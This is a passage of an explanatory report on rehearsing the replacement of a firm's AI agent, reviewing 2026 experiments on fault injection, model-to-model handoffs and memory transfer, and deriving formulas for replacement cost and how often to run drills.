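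Faults that produced no error were often the most harmful. In the AgentChaos tests, cutting a response off partway did more damage than an outright error, because agents notice errors and retry. In *AgentCheck* (2026), which alters the results that tools return, five agent configurations averaged about 9 out of 10 when a tool visibly failed and below 5 when it returned bad data. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disturbed messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing. A firm that waits for error alerts before it stops a drill could therefore miss much of the damage, so people need to check a sample of finished work every day.

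Zhou and colleagues also compared ways of organizing the agents. Under these faults, agents in a flat arrangement completed 53.0% of tasks, while those in sequential and hierarchical arrangements completed about 3%. Much of the advantage came from agents having another way to get the information they needed. This is a good reason to give the stand-in direct access to the original invoices and contracts, even if it also gets the incumbent's notes.

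Slowdowns can spread as well. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one message by a second in runs of ChatDev, a team of software-writing agents, which lengthened the runs by an average of 59 seconds. The median increase was 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for most of the average. ChatDev's running time may also vary without any fault, which is another reason for the payments firm to keep a control group.

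Even with detailed logs, the cause of a failure can be hard to find. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, gave models the records of 275 runs and asked which of ten faults, if any, had occurred. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the fault correctly 24.8% of the time. The firm should record exactly what it switched off and when, because it may not be able to work this out afterwards.

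In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) gave each agent in a team a 30% chance of being shut down partway through its work. If an agent stopped responding, a coordinating agent created a replacement with a revised description of the role. On a test of building graphical programs, the team passed 75.3% of checks without shutdowns and 71.1% with them. MetaGPT, a team without this replacement system, fell from 70.5% to 7.4%. When Lee and colleagues raised the chance of a shutdown to 60%, their team still passed 68.4%.

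These results show that automatic replacement can work well when the role is fully described and the task is short. The removed agents had held their roles only since the start of the task, so they hadn't built up a year of exceptions that a replacement would lack. According to the published procedure, a replacement also receives the original request and starts again, so it doesn't have to continue half-finished work. The payments firm can't start again with an invoice that the incumbent has half paid. MA-Mesh is good evidence about restarting a role, but it hardly tests concealed dependence. None of the other experiments removes an agent.

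### When the drill causes the damage

A drill can cause the very outage it is meant to prepare for. Planned removals have gone wrong at Google. In one case, Walcer and colleagues report, engineers deleted a single database field in a payments system in March 2022, after removing every use of it from the code. One part of the system was slow to receive the new code and still needed the field, so customers could not complete their transactions. The engineers had good reason to think the deletion was safe, and the manager of the payments firm could make the same mistake when removing an agent.

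The usual reply is that the dependence already existed and would have caused trouble eventually. This is a good argument if the firm is likely to lose the agent without warning, but a weaker one if the firm plans to retire the agent in two months and is already building a successor, because the drill would mostly duplicate that work.

Staff also need the practice. Engineers writing for @Scale in June 2026 noted that major outages are so rare that people hardly ever use the recovery tools and may struggle to use them correctly under stress. A drill lets staff make their first attempt while the incumbent can still come back within minutes, which it could not do in a real loss.

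A drill may harm people who don't benefit from it. A small supplier who gets paid ten days late, for example, gains nothing from the firm's better emergency plan. The firm should cover any costs the delay causes and give suppliers a quick way to reach a person. If one mistake could injure somebody, the firm should go no further than the parallel run and practise the rest on a copy of the system, even though it will learn less.

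Stop rules involve a similar trade-off. A firm that ends the drill at the first complaint will cause little harm, but it will miss problems that take three weeks to appear. A better rule is to stop at once for damage the firm can't repair and let the budget absorb ordinary delays and corrections. If the firm stops on day four, it should record the remaining 13 days as untested.

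## What handoffs between AI models have cost in experiments

A *handoff* is the transfer of unfinished work from one agent to another. On the first morning of a drill, for example, the stand-in at the payments firm inherits the incumbent's unfinished invoices, such as one that is waiting for a supplier's order number or one that is due in two parts with only the first paid. How much a handoff sets the work back depends largely on what the successor can read about the earlier work. Several groups of researchers measured this effect in 2026, most of them using programming tasks because software tests can check automatically whether the successor finished the job.

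### Taking over a half-finished programming task

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted an agent partway through each of 75 programming tasks and had another agent take over. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a real problem in a public software project and official tests check the fix. An open model, Qwen3.6-27B, began each task. The researchers stopped it after its first change to the code, after its first test result and, if a test had failed, after its next change to the code, which gave them 181 interruption points.

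The successor always received the original request and the files as the first agent had left them. In one condition it received nothing else. In each of the others it also received either the full *trajectory* (the record of an agent's reasoning, actions and results on a task so far), a free-form summary of the earlier work, or a note on it with fixed headings such as files changed, latest test result and remaining uncertainty. Three models served as successors, for 2,172 runs in all. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of events per takeover, counting each model action and each tool response as an event.

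| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Files only | 99 events, 46.4% | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
| Files and full trajectory | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
| Files and summary | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
| Files and fixed-heading note | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

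A record of any kind cut the median number of events by 20 to 59% and the amount of text the successor had to process by 42 to 63%. KC and Budathoki call the extra effort a poor record causes *handoff debt*. The gains in tasks solved were smaller and less consistent. The full trajectory raised every successor's success rate by 6 to 15 percentage points. Summaries and notes clearly helped Devstral, but Qwen's and Gemma's gains of 1 to 5 points could be due to chance.

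The success rates are inflated because the first agent had already solved the task at 61 of the 181 interruption points. At the 110 points where the task was still unsolved and the agent hadn't broken anything else, successors finished 14 to 24% of tasks with only the files and 24 to 28% with the most helpful kind of record.

Successors also damaged finished work. When Devstral inherited a solved task without any record, 23% of its results failed the tests, compared with 2% when it had a summary. It presumably changed correct code that it didn't recognize as finished. A stand-in at the payments firm could do the same by "correcting" a deliberate exception, so after a swap the firm should check a sample of settled invoices as well as the open ones.

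A record of the earlier work was especially useful when the handoff came after a failed test. In those cases, Devstral solved 19.4% of tasks with the files alone and 38.7% with either the trajectory or a summary. The files show the latest change but not the failure that prompted it. Similarly, the firm's accounting system may list a payment as "on hold" without recording that the bank has already rejected it.

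KC and Budathoki did not count the tokens used to write the summaries, but the number was probably small. A summary saved the Qwen successor about a million tokens of reading (a token is a piece of text, roughly four characters long). To write it, a model had to read a trajectory of around 80,000 characters, or 20,000 tokens. By that rough measure, summaries save as many tokens as they use even if a successor needs only one in 50 of them. The savings in money are smaller, since providers charge less for text that a model has just processed, but good records still seem to cost much less than the work they save.

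The summaries sometimes left out an exact test command or a warning that mattered for the next change. Some successors also relied on the first agent's mistaken interpretation, even though they had instructions to check it.

### When the successor is stronger or weaker

A firm that loses its agent may have to use a cheaper model for a while, or it may choose to upgrade. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested switches in both directions in the middle of SWE-bench tasks. They paired a cheap, weaker model with an expensive, stronger one in two families, Claude (Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7) and GPT-5.6 (Luna and Sol). They made each switch at one of seven points in the first half of a typical run and compared results only on tasks still unfinished by then. The experiment took 58,000 runs.

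Their main measure, *quality recovery*, is the share of the stronger model's advantage that a mixed run achieves:

Q = (P_mixed − P_weak) / (P_strong − P_weak)

Here P is the percentage of tasks solved. Q is 0% when the mixed run only matches the weaker model alone and 100% when it matches the stronger one. Haiku alone solved 60.7% of tasks and Opus alone solved 79.2%. When Opus took over from Haiku with the full trajectory, it solved 69.2%, so Q is (69.2 − 60.7) / (79.2 − 60.7), or 46%. Ganz and colleagues report 47% because they calculate Q at each switch point and average the results.

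The successor kept the edited files in every condition below. Only the record of how the first model had produced them differed.

| Record passed on | Opus after Haiku | Sol after Luna | Haiku after Opus | Luna after Sol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full trajectory | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the first model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the successor | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
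| None | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

The stronger models did best when they couldn't see the weaker model's trajectory. Removing it raised the share of tasks solved by 3.1 percentage points for Opus and 12.2 for Sol. The weaker models did worst without the stronger model's trajectory, losing 4.7 and 5.6 points. All four 95% confidence intervals exclude zero.

Ganz and colleagues also measured how much of the weaker model's price advantage survived the switch:

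K = (C_strong − C_mixed) / (C_strong − C_weak)

where C is the average cost per task. When Haiku followed Opus with the full trajectory, K was 80%. In the other direction it was −285%, which means that the switch cost far more than using Opus from the start. Opus spent an average of $0.72 per task when it worked alone, but the mixed runs cost $1.61, partly because Opus had to process Haiku's long history again at every step. Scrapping Haiku's work and starting afresh with Opus would have cost only $0.90, including what Haiku had already spent, and would have solved more tasks. The GPT pair was different. Continuing with the full trajectory cost $0.36 and restarting would have cost $0.51, so the restart bought better results at a higher price.

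If a provider withdraws a model without warning, the model can't write a note for its successor, but the successor can write its own summary from the trajectory. In the table, the difference in tasks solved between these two methods was at most about 3 points for the Claude models and less than 1 point for the GPT models. The firm therefore loses little without the note, provided it has kept the trajectory log somewhere it can still reach.

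In a separate comparison, telling the successor, Opus, that a different model had done the earlier work raised its quality recovery only modestly, from 48% to 55%. That was still below the 64% it reached with no trajectory.

Later switches worked less well for the stronger models. With the full trajectory, quality recovery fell from 57% to 39% for Opus and from 44% to 30% for Sol between the earlier and later switch points. Harder tasks may explain some of this, since easy ones tend to finish before a late switch. But without the trajectory, the drop was only about half as large for Opus and a third as large for Sol, so the longer history probably contributed too.

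### AgentBaton as a further check

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBaton*, ran a similar comparison with other models and longer tasks. The weaker model was Qwen3.8-27B and the stronger ones were GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The researchers switched models after 30% or 75% of the first model's usual run, on a set of terminal tasks and on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. They put the trajectory directly into the successor's prompt or saved it as a log file that the successor could search, rather than dropping it.

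When a stronger model took over, the log file gave better results in 10 of 12 comparisons and tied in one. On DeepSWE, Qwen alone solved 29.2% of tasks and Kimi alone solved 73.5%. When Kimi took over late in Qwen's run, it solved 37.2% with the history in its prompt and 50.4% with the log file. By Ganz and colleagues' measure, quality recovery was 18% with the history and 48% with the log file. Even with the log file, Kimi lost about half of its advantage by starting from Qwen's work.

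When Qwen took over from GLM or Kimi, having the history in the prompt worked better than having it in a log file in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. When Qwen took over from GPT-5.6 Sol, the log file worked better in three of four. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because Sol's provider hides the model's full reasoning, so the history contains less that could guide a successor. A firm that uses a closed model may have the same gap in its own logs and should check before relying on them.

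The timing of the handoff also mattered. When Qwen took over after Kimi had completed 45% of its usual run, it solved 72.6% of DeepSWE tasks, nearly as many as Kimi alone. Li and colleagues looked at cases in which Qwen failed after an early handoff but succeeded after the next one. By the later point, the stronger model had usually produced a working draft, tested it, and narrowed the remaining work to a specific problem. In one case the draft failed its test, but the stronger model had located the fault, and Qwen could then write a correct version.

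The stronger models were poor at judging when to hand over a task. Li and colleagues described these signs to the models and asked them to hand over when the signs appeared. Kimi never handed over in 113 tasks, GLM did in six, and Sol did in all 113 but saved less than a third of its cost. The researchers therefore trained a small separate model to decide when to hand over. It cut the average cost by 65.9%, though they counted locally run models as free. In 12 of 22 combinations of models and benchmarks, the success rate changed by less than 5% of its original value.

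The payments firm can use the same signs to sort its open cases on the first day of a planned swap. A weaker stand-in can probably finish a case if the incumbent has matched the invoice to its order and received the supplier's answer, so that only the payment remains. If the incumbent was still working out which order the invoice belongs to, a clerk or a stronger model should probably restart the matching.

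### When one model reads another's memory

Programming tasks end within hours, but an agent in a long-held role accumulates memory. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) tested what happens when a new model inherits such a memory. They wrote 48 artificial histories containing facts, corrections and contradictions, with 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so a model could learn them only from the history. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each turned the histories into records. Each model then answered questions using its own records and the other model's.

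Their measure of *retained performance after swap* compares a model's score on inherited records with its score on records it wrote itself:

S = (score on the other model's records − chance) / (score on its own records − chance)

Guessing would score practically zero here, so S is a model's accuracy with the other model's notes divided by its accuracy with its own. Qwen answered 47.2% of questions correctly from its own free-form notes and 33.9% from Llama's, so its S is 0.72. Llama did better with Qwen's notes, answering 47.5% correctly compared with 37.6% from its own, so its S is 1.26.

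When Qwen and Llama swapped notes, Qwen's score fell by 13.3 points and Llama's rose by 9.9, so the average change was small. Both models did better with Qwen's notes, by an average of 11.6 points. If each model also had an equal advantage in reading its own notes, that advantage would be only about 1.7 points, so most of the effect came from who had written the notes. In a preliminary test, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, and Llama's kept 64.5%. Rewriting the notes in the reader's own style didn't help.

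Even without a swap, the notes were a poor substitute for the original history. Qwen scored 91.1% on the questions when it could read the whole history, about twice its score from its own notes. Goyal and Ray attribute about 80% of the errors in answers from notes to information the models lost while writing the notes.

Records in a fixed format did much better. A model had to enter each fact in set fields, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date. Llama scored about 84.5% and Qwen 98.8%, and changing which model wrote the records altered either score by about a tenth of a point at most. But Goyal and Ray had designed the fields around the kinds of facts in their histories. A table of suppliers works well for payment terms and account numbers, but it has no place for "hold this one until the warehouse emails" unless somebody has added a column for such conditions. The firm could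 use fixed fields for the facts it expects and keep the original messages for the rest.

Goyal and Ray also define a *cost to recover*, the price of the cheapest repair that brings the new model up to a chosen share of the score it would get from records it wrote itself. The cost is infinite if none of the repairs they tried works. With a target of 90%, rewriting the old notes failed for all 48 histories in both directions, because a model can't restore facts that are missing from the notes. When Qwen could use the original history, it reached the target in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of 76 cents. Llama never reached it, because it hit its output limit every time.

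Llama's failures also suggest that repairing inherited notes can do harm. Llama already scored higher on Qwen's notes than on its own, so the inherited notes were, on average, above the target before Llama rewrote them, and the rewriting apparently made them worse. In a related test, Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites. A supplier's note without the account number is of little use to an accounts department. The firm should save an untouched copy of the old model's memory before a new model rewrites it.

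A change to the search system can also stop an agent from finding records that nobody has edited. Many agents find old records through a numerical index, and Goyal and Ray upgraded the model that builds such an index. Accuracy rose by 11.9 points when they rebuilt the whole index, but by only 5.0 when they rebuilt half. The search gave no error message with the half-rebuilt index, so a firm would have had no obvious sign that it was missing records.

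A short test can catch the worst cases. Scores on 20 fixed questions tracked scores on the other 140 fairly well, but with an average error of about 10 points. Before a swap, the payments firm could ask the new model 20 questions about unusual suppliers. It could postpone the swap if the score were very poor, though a good score wouldn't rule out a serious gap.

### Summaries of summaries

Goyal and Ray's notes passed from one model to another only once, but over a year an agent may condense its notes dozens of times, and several models may hold the role. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied repeated handoffs in 56 small text games with hidden rules. Either one agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, or eight agents played one round each and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. For four of the six models tested, the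 eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did after four rounds. The other two models did worse.

Liu varied the handoff on the ten games where each model lost the most. A new agent with the complete record of earlier rounds did about as well as one that had played them, so changing the agent did not clearly hurt performance. For the two strongest models, 70% and 82% of the loss occurred because each agent wrote its note from the previous note. Notes of the same length worked much better when the writer could consult the full record. A person could state all the rules of any game in 300 characters, so the length of the note was not the main problem. Telling agents to write better notes made little difference.

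Liu's explanation is that some rules become clear only after several rounds. An agent that has seen one round doesn't know which odd detail matters, so it leaves the detail out of its note, and the next agent can't compare that detail with its own observations. False statements also tended to persist. In the two strongest models' chains, the next note repeated 49 to 60% of them and corrected only 16 to 20%.

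Suppose a supplier's bank rejects payments made on the last working day of a quarter. After the first rejection, the agent notes that the payment went through on the second attempt, then drops this as unimportant when it next condenses its notes. When a payment is rejected again three months later, it looks like a new problem. An agent that could still read the original bank messages might notice the pattern. Any routine that condenses the agent's memory should therefore work from the original records each time. If the firm can't keep those, a longer note is the next best choice. With one model, raising the note's limit from 300 to 1,500 characters worked slightly better than giving the writer the full record.

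### Why history helps some successors and hurts others

KC and Budathoki found that the full trajectory helped every successor, whereas Ganz and colleagues found that stronger successors did better without it. The two results are fairly consistent given who wrote the trajectories. In KC and Budathoki's main experiment, Qwen wrote all of them, and when successors received only the files, Qwen solved more of the interrupted tasks than Gemma or Devstral. The successors were thus about as good as the first agent or worse. Devstral, the weakest, gained the most from the trajectory, much as Haiku and Luna gained from following stronger models.

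A stronger model's trajectory contains solutions that a weaker successor might not have found. When a weaker model hands off to a stronger one, the successor has to read through the weaker model's wrong turns and may also copy its way of working, the behavior transfer that Choi and colleagues measured. Without the trajectory, the successor has to do extra work to find out what the first model did. Sol's mixed runs averaged 25 steps without Luna's trajectory and 17 with it, but Sol solved 12 percentage points more of the tasks without it.

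How much a successor needs the history also depends on what it can learn elsewhere. In SWE-bench, the original request describes the whole problem, so a strong model can ignore the history and still know what to do. Ganz and colleagues also tried conversations in which the user revealed one requirement at a time. A stronger Claude model that took over with the full history recovered 86% of the quality gap. In a web-research task, where the first model had already gathered some of the evidence, the stronger GPT model recovered 96%. They didn't test these tasks without the history, but a successor that never saw the earlier requirements could hardly have met them.

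The payments role is closer to that conversation than to a programming task, because suppliers and colleagues have sent the agent its instructions over many months. Even a much stronger stand-in needs those messages, but it may do better without the incumbent's reasoning about them. The firm should therefore store the two separately. It can give a stronger stand-in the original messages and payment records, and keep the incumbent's reasoning in a log file for the stand-in to read if it gets stuck. A weaker stand-in should probably get everything. No experiment has tested exactly this division, so the firm should try it on a copy of the system first.

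### Work that the successor can't repeat

When Opus took over from Haiku, starting again was the best choice, because an agent can discard a half-finished program without harming anyone. Starting again can do harm if the first model has already made a payment. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay an invoice and send the receipt. The first model pays, and a second takes over before the receipt is sent. If the second model starts again, it pays twice. If it sees the payment and assumes that the task is complete, nobody gets the receipt.

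The proposed solution is to list what is done and what remains before the successor makes a plan. The successor must then submit its whole plan, and software checks that it covers everything on the list and repeats nothing. The successor can change the live system only after the plan passes this check, and a task counts as complete only when the system returns a matching confirmation. In five simulated environments, runs that began with GPT-5.4-mini and passed to GPT-5.5 completed 70.8% of tasks, at about a third of the cost of using GPT-5.5 alone, which completed 69.6%.

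The list can be incomplete. In an independent check, the lists included 62 of the 68 lasting changes that the successors still had to make. A successor could have skipped the other six without failing the software's check. At the payments firm, the bank's confirmations are the safest source for what has already happened, but they don't include a promise to call a supplier back. Before a planned swap, clerks could ask suppliers with open invoices what they are still expecting.

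### How far the results apply to a long-held role

These handoffs all happened after an agent had worked only briefly. KC and Budathoki's first agent typically needed 107 events to complete a task, and the latest switch in Ganz and colleagues' experiment came after 94 steps. An agent that handles 600 invoices a day takes more steps than that within hours. In a small simulation, Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (*The Agent Board*, 2026) found that a note can replace an agent's history only if it lists the facts the agent will need. Choosing those facts is probably harder after a year of invoices than after a few hours of programming.

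The findings have other limits. Goyal and Ray's two models were small even for 2026, and larger ones would probably write more complete notes. Goyal and Ray also used artificial histories, and Liu used artificial games. Most of the studies ran each combination of task and condition only once, so the averages are more reliable than any single case. The dollar costs depend on what providers charged at the time, and a discount on repeated text could change whether continuing or restarting is cheaper.

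A larger gap is that the successor in the programming experiments always received a complete description of the task. The payments firm's stand-in can't be given one, because the firm is partly trying to find out which duties nobody has written down. The 20 to 59% saving in events therefore estimates how much a record helps with a known task, and is little guide to what it takes to replace an agent in a whole role.

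No study involved an organization that had worked with an agent for months. The closest is *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which teams of coding agents turned recurring problems into rules, such as requiring a second agent to review any change to a shared part of the program. The researchers then gave the rules to new agents working on a different product. The new agents' programs behaved correctly in 25.4% of checks without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. This suggests the firm should build a rule such as "confirm every new bank account by phone" into the payment system, where it will apply to any successor. But the agents in *Relic* had written their rules down, and no suppliers or colleagues had grown used to the old team.

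## Turning a drill into a replacement cost and a schedule

A drill gives the firm error counts, staff hours and a list of things that went wrong. The firm has to convert these into money to decide whether to change agents or when to run the next drill. The cost figure has to come from the firm's own drill because laboratory studies of handoffs measured short tasks.

### The cost of one replacement

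The replacement cost has three parts. The set-up work and the shortfall while the stand-in learns occur only once. Any shortfall that remains after that costs money every week, so the firm should record it separately.

Suppose a small firm's agent handles 1,000 invoices a week and gets 98% of them right. Each error costs the firm $20. Setting up a stand-in costs $6,000, and the stand-in improves for three weeks before it levels off at 95%:

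| Week | Invoices handled correctly | Extra errors compared with 95% | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80% | 150 | $3,000 |
| 2 | 90% | 50 | $1,000 |
| 3 | 94% | 10 | $200 |
| 4 onward | 95% | 0 | $0 |

The learning shortfall is $4,200, which brings the one-off cost to $10,200. The stand-in also makes 30 more errors a week than the incumbent did, even after it has settled, so the lasting gap is $600 a week. In general,

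R = S + v × k × Σ(q\* − qₜ)

G = v × k × (q₀ − q\*)

where R is the one-off cost, G the weekly lasting gap, S the set-up cost, v the number of invoices a week and k the cost of an error. The incumbent's accuracy is q₀, the stand-in's accuracy in week t is qₜ, and its settled accuracy is q\*. Over H weeks, the replacement costs R + G × H, or $41,400 in the first year. If the firm wanted to switch to this stand-in for good, the stand-in would have to be at least $796 a week cheaper to run for the change to pay off within a year.

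Error counts leave out some of the cost of a drill. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of AI chatbots in South Korea to work without them for four days. Some postponed tasks until the study ended or gave them up, and some accepted lower quality. They often underestimated how long their work would take, and one reported adjusting schedules or working overtime. More than half of the ten were students, so the study is weak evidence of how common these effects are in firms. A firm should still add overtime and unfinished work to the cost of a drill, unless the $20 per error already includes them.

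### Why two weeks are too short

A two-week drill ends with the stand-in at 90%, before it reaches the 95% level. Its results therefore support very different estimates of the first-year cost, which is actually $41,400. A manager who thinks the stand-in will stay at 90% would calculate a one-off cost of $8,000 and a lasting gap of $1,600 a week, or $91,200 in the first year. Another might notice that the gap to the incumbent shrank from 18 points to 8, expect it to keep shrinking at that rate until it disappears, and estimate a total of about $12,500.

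Running the drill for four more weeks would settle the question. The extra errors would cost only $2,600 because the stand-in's most expensive weeks are already over. If the firm can't keep the incumbent away that long, it can let the stand-in continue on a copy of the system, with reviewers correcting its decisions as they would in live work. The result will be less reliable because suppliers won't answer the stand-in's questions.

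### A weaker stand-in or an entrenched incumbent

The lasting gap doesn't show why the stand-in does worse. The stand-in may be a weaker model, or the incumbent may have become *entrenched*, meaning that part of its advantage comes from what it has stored, and what people and other systems have come to expect of it, during its time in the role.

To tell ability from entrenchment, the firm can compare both agents on similar work where neither has a history. Suppose it signs up 40 new suppliers and assigns half at random to each agent. Both agents start with the firm's written procedures and an empty memory. If the incumbent's model settles at 97% and the stand-in at 95%, the stand-in is 2 points weaker at this kind of work. The gap in the old role was 3 points, so roughly $400 of the $600 a week reflects the difference in ability and $200 reflects entrenchment.

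Comparing the stand-in's first weeks in both settings divides the learning shortfall in the same way. In the old role, the stand-in fell short of its settled level by a total of 21 percentage points over three weeks. If the total is 12 points with the new suppliers, then this stand-in would lose $2,400 of the $4,200 in any new job of this kind, and the other $1,800 comes from taking over a role that someone else has shaped.

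Emptying the incumbent's memory and giving it old invoices would show only how much its notes help. Comparing the agents on new suppliers' invoices removes more of the incumbent's advantage, because those suppliers have also formed no habits around it. The comparison can still mislead if the new invoices are easier, because two agents that differ by 3 points on hard cases may differ by 1 on simple ones. The firm should choose new suppliers that resemble the old ones in size and type of invoice.

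### The trend in the cost

A one-off cost of $10,200 is hard to judge by itself, since some roles are expensive to hand over from the first day. It is more informative to see whether the cost rises while the same agent stays in place. Suppose the firm repeats the drill after 26 weeks and the one-off cost is now $16,000. It has grown by

($16,000 − $10,200) / 26 ≈ $223 a week

Steady growth like this is the best sign of entrenchment, because a stand-in that was weak to begin with would have been about equally weak both times. (If the firm made repairs after the first drill, the second period started from a lower cost and the true growth is higher.)

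The comparison works only if other conditions stay the same. If the firm grows from 1,000 to 1,500 invoices a week, the learning shortfall rises from $4,200 to $6,300 even if nobody has become more dependent on the agent. The firm should therefore calculate the shortfall per 1,000 invoices.

A better stand-in would do the opposite and hide the growth. The firm should use the same model version in both drills if it can. If the provider has retired that version, the firm can compare the two stand-ins on work that is new to both, provided it saved the invoices and the old stand-in's results. The difference in results gives a rough correction.

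The firm can also check which part of the cost has grown. Rising set-up costs suggest that engineers have built more around the agent. If the learning shortfall has grown, the firm should look for undocumented exceptions. An increase in the lasting gap is more worrying because the stand-in never catches up, so the firm should track that gap separately. If it rises from $600 to $800 a week, the firm loses an extra $10,400 a year.

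### How often to run a drill

Frequent drills are expensive, but long intervals let hidden costs build up. Let c be the cost of a drill, λ the weekly chance that the firm is forced to give up its agent, and g the weekly growth in hidden replacement cost. (This g is a growth rate, not a rival agent's weekly advantage.) Assume that each drill leads to repairs that remove the growth since the last one. If the firm runs a drill every T weeks, the hidden cost averages gT/2, so the expected weekly cost is

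c/T + λgT/2

The first term falls as T increases and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives −c/T² + λg/2 = 0, and therefore

T = √(2c / (λg))

In the example, a two-week drill costs $6,000 to set up and causes 260 more errors than the incumbent would have made. Those extra errors cost $5,200, so c is $11,200. With λ at 0.01 and g at $223, T is about 100 weeks. If hidden costs would be ten times as high in a real emergency as in a drill, T falls to about 32 weeks.

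Computer engineers use the same rule to decide how often a long calculation should save its progress. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation of the version that J. W. Young published in 1974:

T = √(2 × average time between failures × time needed to save)

If a system fails once an hour on average and saving takes one second, it should save about every 1.4 minutes. For drills, 1/λ is the average time between forced exits, and c/g replaces the saving time. In the example, c/g is 50 weeks because a drill costs as much as the hidden cost grows in 50 weeks.

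The rule is accurate only if saving takes far less time than the average gap between failures. One second is tiny compared with an hour, but 50 weeks is half of 100. Over a 100-week interval, the chance of at least one forced exit is about 63%, and the simple formula ignores the fact that an exit also ends the old agent's growth in hidden cost. If each exit resets the hidden cost and restarts the schedule, the expected weekly cost becomes

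g − λ(gT − c) / (e^(λT) − 1)

This reaches its minimum of $156 at about 120 weeks. At 100 weeks it is $158, so the simple formula still gives a reasonable interval.

Under the more exact formula, if the firm runs no drills, it eventually pays for all of the growth, at an average of $223 a week. Drills save only about $65 a week, or $3,400 a year, before the cost of repairs. If a real emergency multiplies the hidden cost by ten, drills reduce the expected cost from $2,230 a week to about $635. The financial case for drills therefore depends mostly on how much worse a real exit would be than a rehearsed one.

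Errors in the inputs have a fairly small effect on the expected cost. If the firm's estimate of g is four times too high or too low, T is off by a factor of two, which raises the expected cost in the simple formula by 25%. Poor repairs matter more. If the firm removes only half of the hidden cost after each drill, the rest carries over, and the best interval drops from 100 weeks to 58. Spending more on repairs may then be cheaper than running more drills.

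Very frequent drills also make little sense if repairs are slow. Saxena and colleagues found a similar limit when errors are detected late. If a fault takes two minutes to detect, saving every 1.4 minutes is too often, and the best interval is slightly above two minutes. Likewise, if the firm needs 20 weeks to write down the exceptions from one drill and change its software, another drill after ten weeks would mostly find the same problems.

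### The chance and the cost of a real exit

The firm can measure c and g, but it has to guess λ, the weekly chance of losing the agent. A λ of 0.01 means a 41% chance of losing it within a year, which may be too high for a company with an ordinary contract and an uncontroversial use. The Pentagon's loss of Claude and the withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026 show that such losses happen, but nobody has counted the firms that avoided them.

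Short outages are easier to count. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis by the company Ookla, which counted the days on which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot received more than ten times its usual number of user problem reports. There were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Some of the rise could come from user growth, because Ookla compared each day with the median for the whole period.

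Most of these disruptions were presumably short, so the firm shouldn't use their rate as λ. With 39 disruptions in 13 weeks, λ would be 3 per week, and the formula would call for a two-week drill about every six weeks. That would be a very expensive way to prepare for outages that last a few hours. The firm can prepare for those by practising its first day without the agent.

Evidence from banking suggests that real exits cost more than planned ones. Drexler and Schoar found in *Do Relationships Matter?* that borrowers whose loan officer went on leave were less likely to get new loans from the bank and more likely to apply elsewhere. According to a World Bank blog post, loan applications fell by 15% and the approval rate by 5%, while the probability of a missed payment rose by 22% and of default by 18%.

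*Do Relationships Matter?* found that these costs were smaller when the bank could expect the absence, as with maternity leave, or when the officer had an incentive to pass on information. A drill usually has both advantages, because the firm has prepared a stand-in and saved the incumbent's notes, so it probably understates the cost of a sudden exit. The study doesn't support the specific factor of ten, and people's relationships with a loan officer may differ from suppliers' dealings with software. It also shows why a firm should count customers who leave, since a tally of invoice errors would not include them.

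### Choosing the dates

If managers always pick a quiet week for the drill, the cost will look too low. Choosing the date at random avoids this, but the method affects how long ago the last drill was when an emergency comes. With a drill exactly every 100 weeks, the average is 50 weeks. If the firm draws each interval at random from between 75 and 125 weeks, the average rises only to 51. If it instead gives every week a 1% chance of a drill, the average is 100 weeks, because some gaps are much longer and an emergency is more likely to fall in a long one.

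Drawing the date from a limited range is therefore almost free. But it gives anyone hiding misconduct 75 safe weeks after each drill, so a firm worried about misconduct should add some shorter surprise absences. For a role with a quarterly cycle, the firm can move the chosen date to the nearest quarter-end.

A firm with ten agents should stagger the drills, running one about every ten weeks. Staff then have fewer problems to handle at a time, and the nine agents still in place provide a comparison. Suppose a new tax form causes trouble during a drill. If the stand-in's error rate is 10 percentage points above the incumbent's usual rate, and the other agents' rates have risen by 1 point, the firm should attribute about 9 points to the swap. The comparison should exclude agents that handle the stand-in's output, since the stand-in's mistakes would affect their error rates too.

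### How much of the result is chance

The estimate of $223 a week is the difference between two measurements that both contain chance variation. If reviewers check every invoice for the three weeks of learning and two weeks at the settled level, the estimate's margin of error is about $49 a week in either direction. This assumes that errors are independent. If they come in batches of four, perhaps because the stand-in misunderstands one supplier who sends four invoices, the margin doubles.

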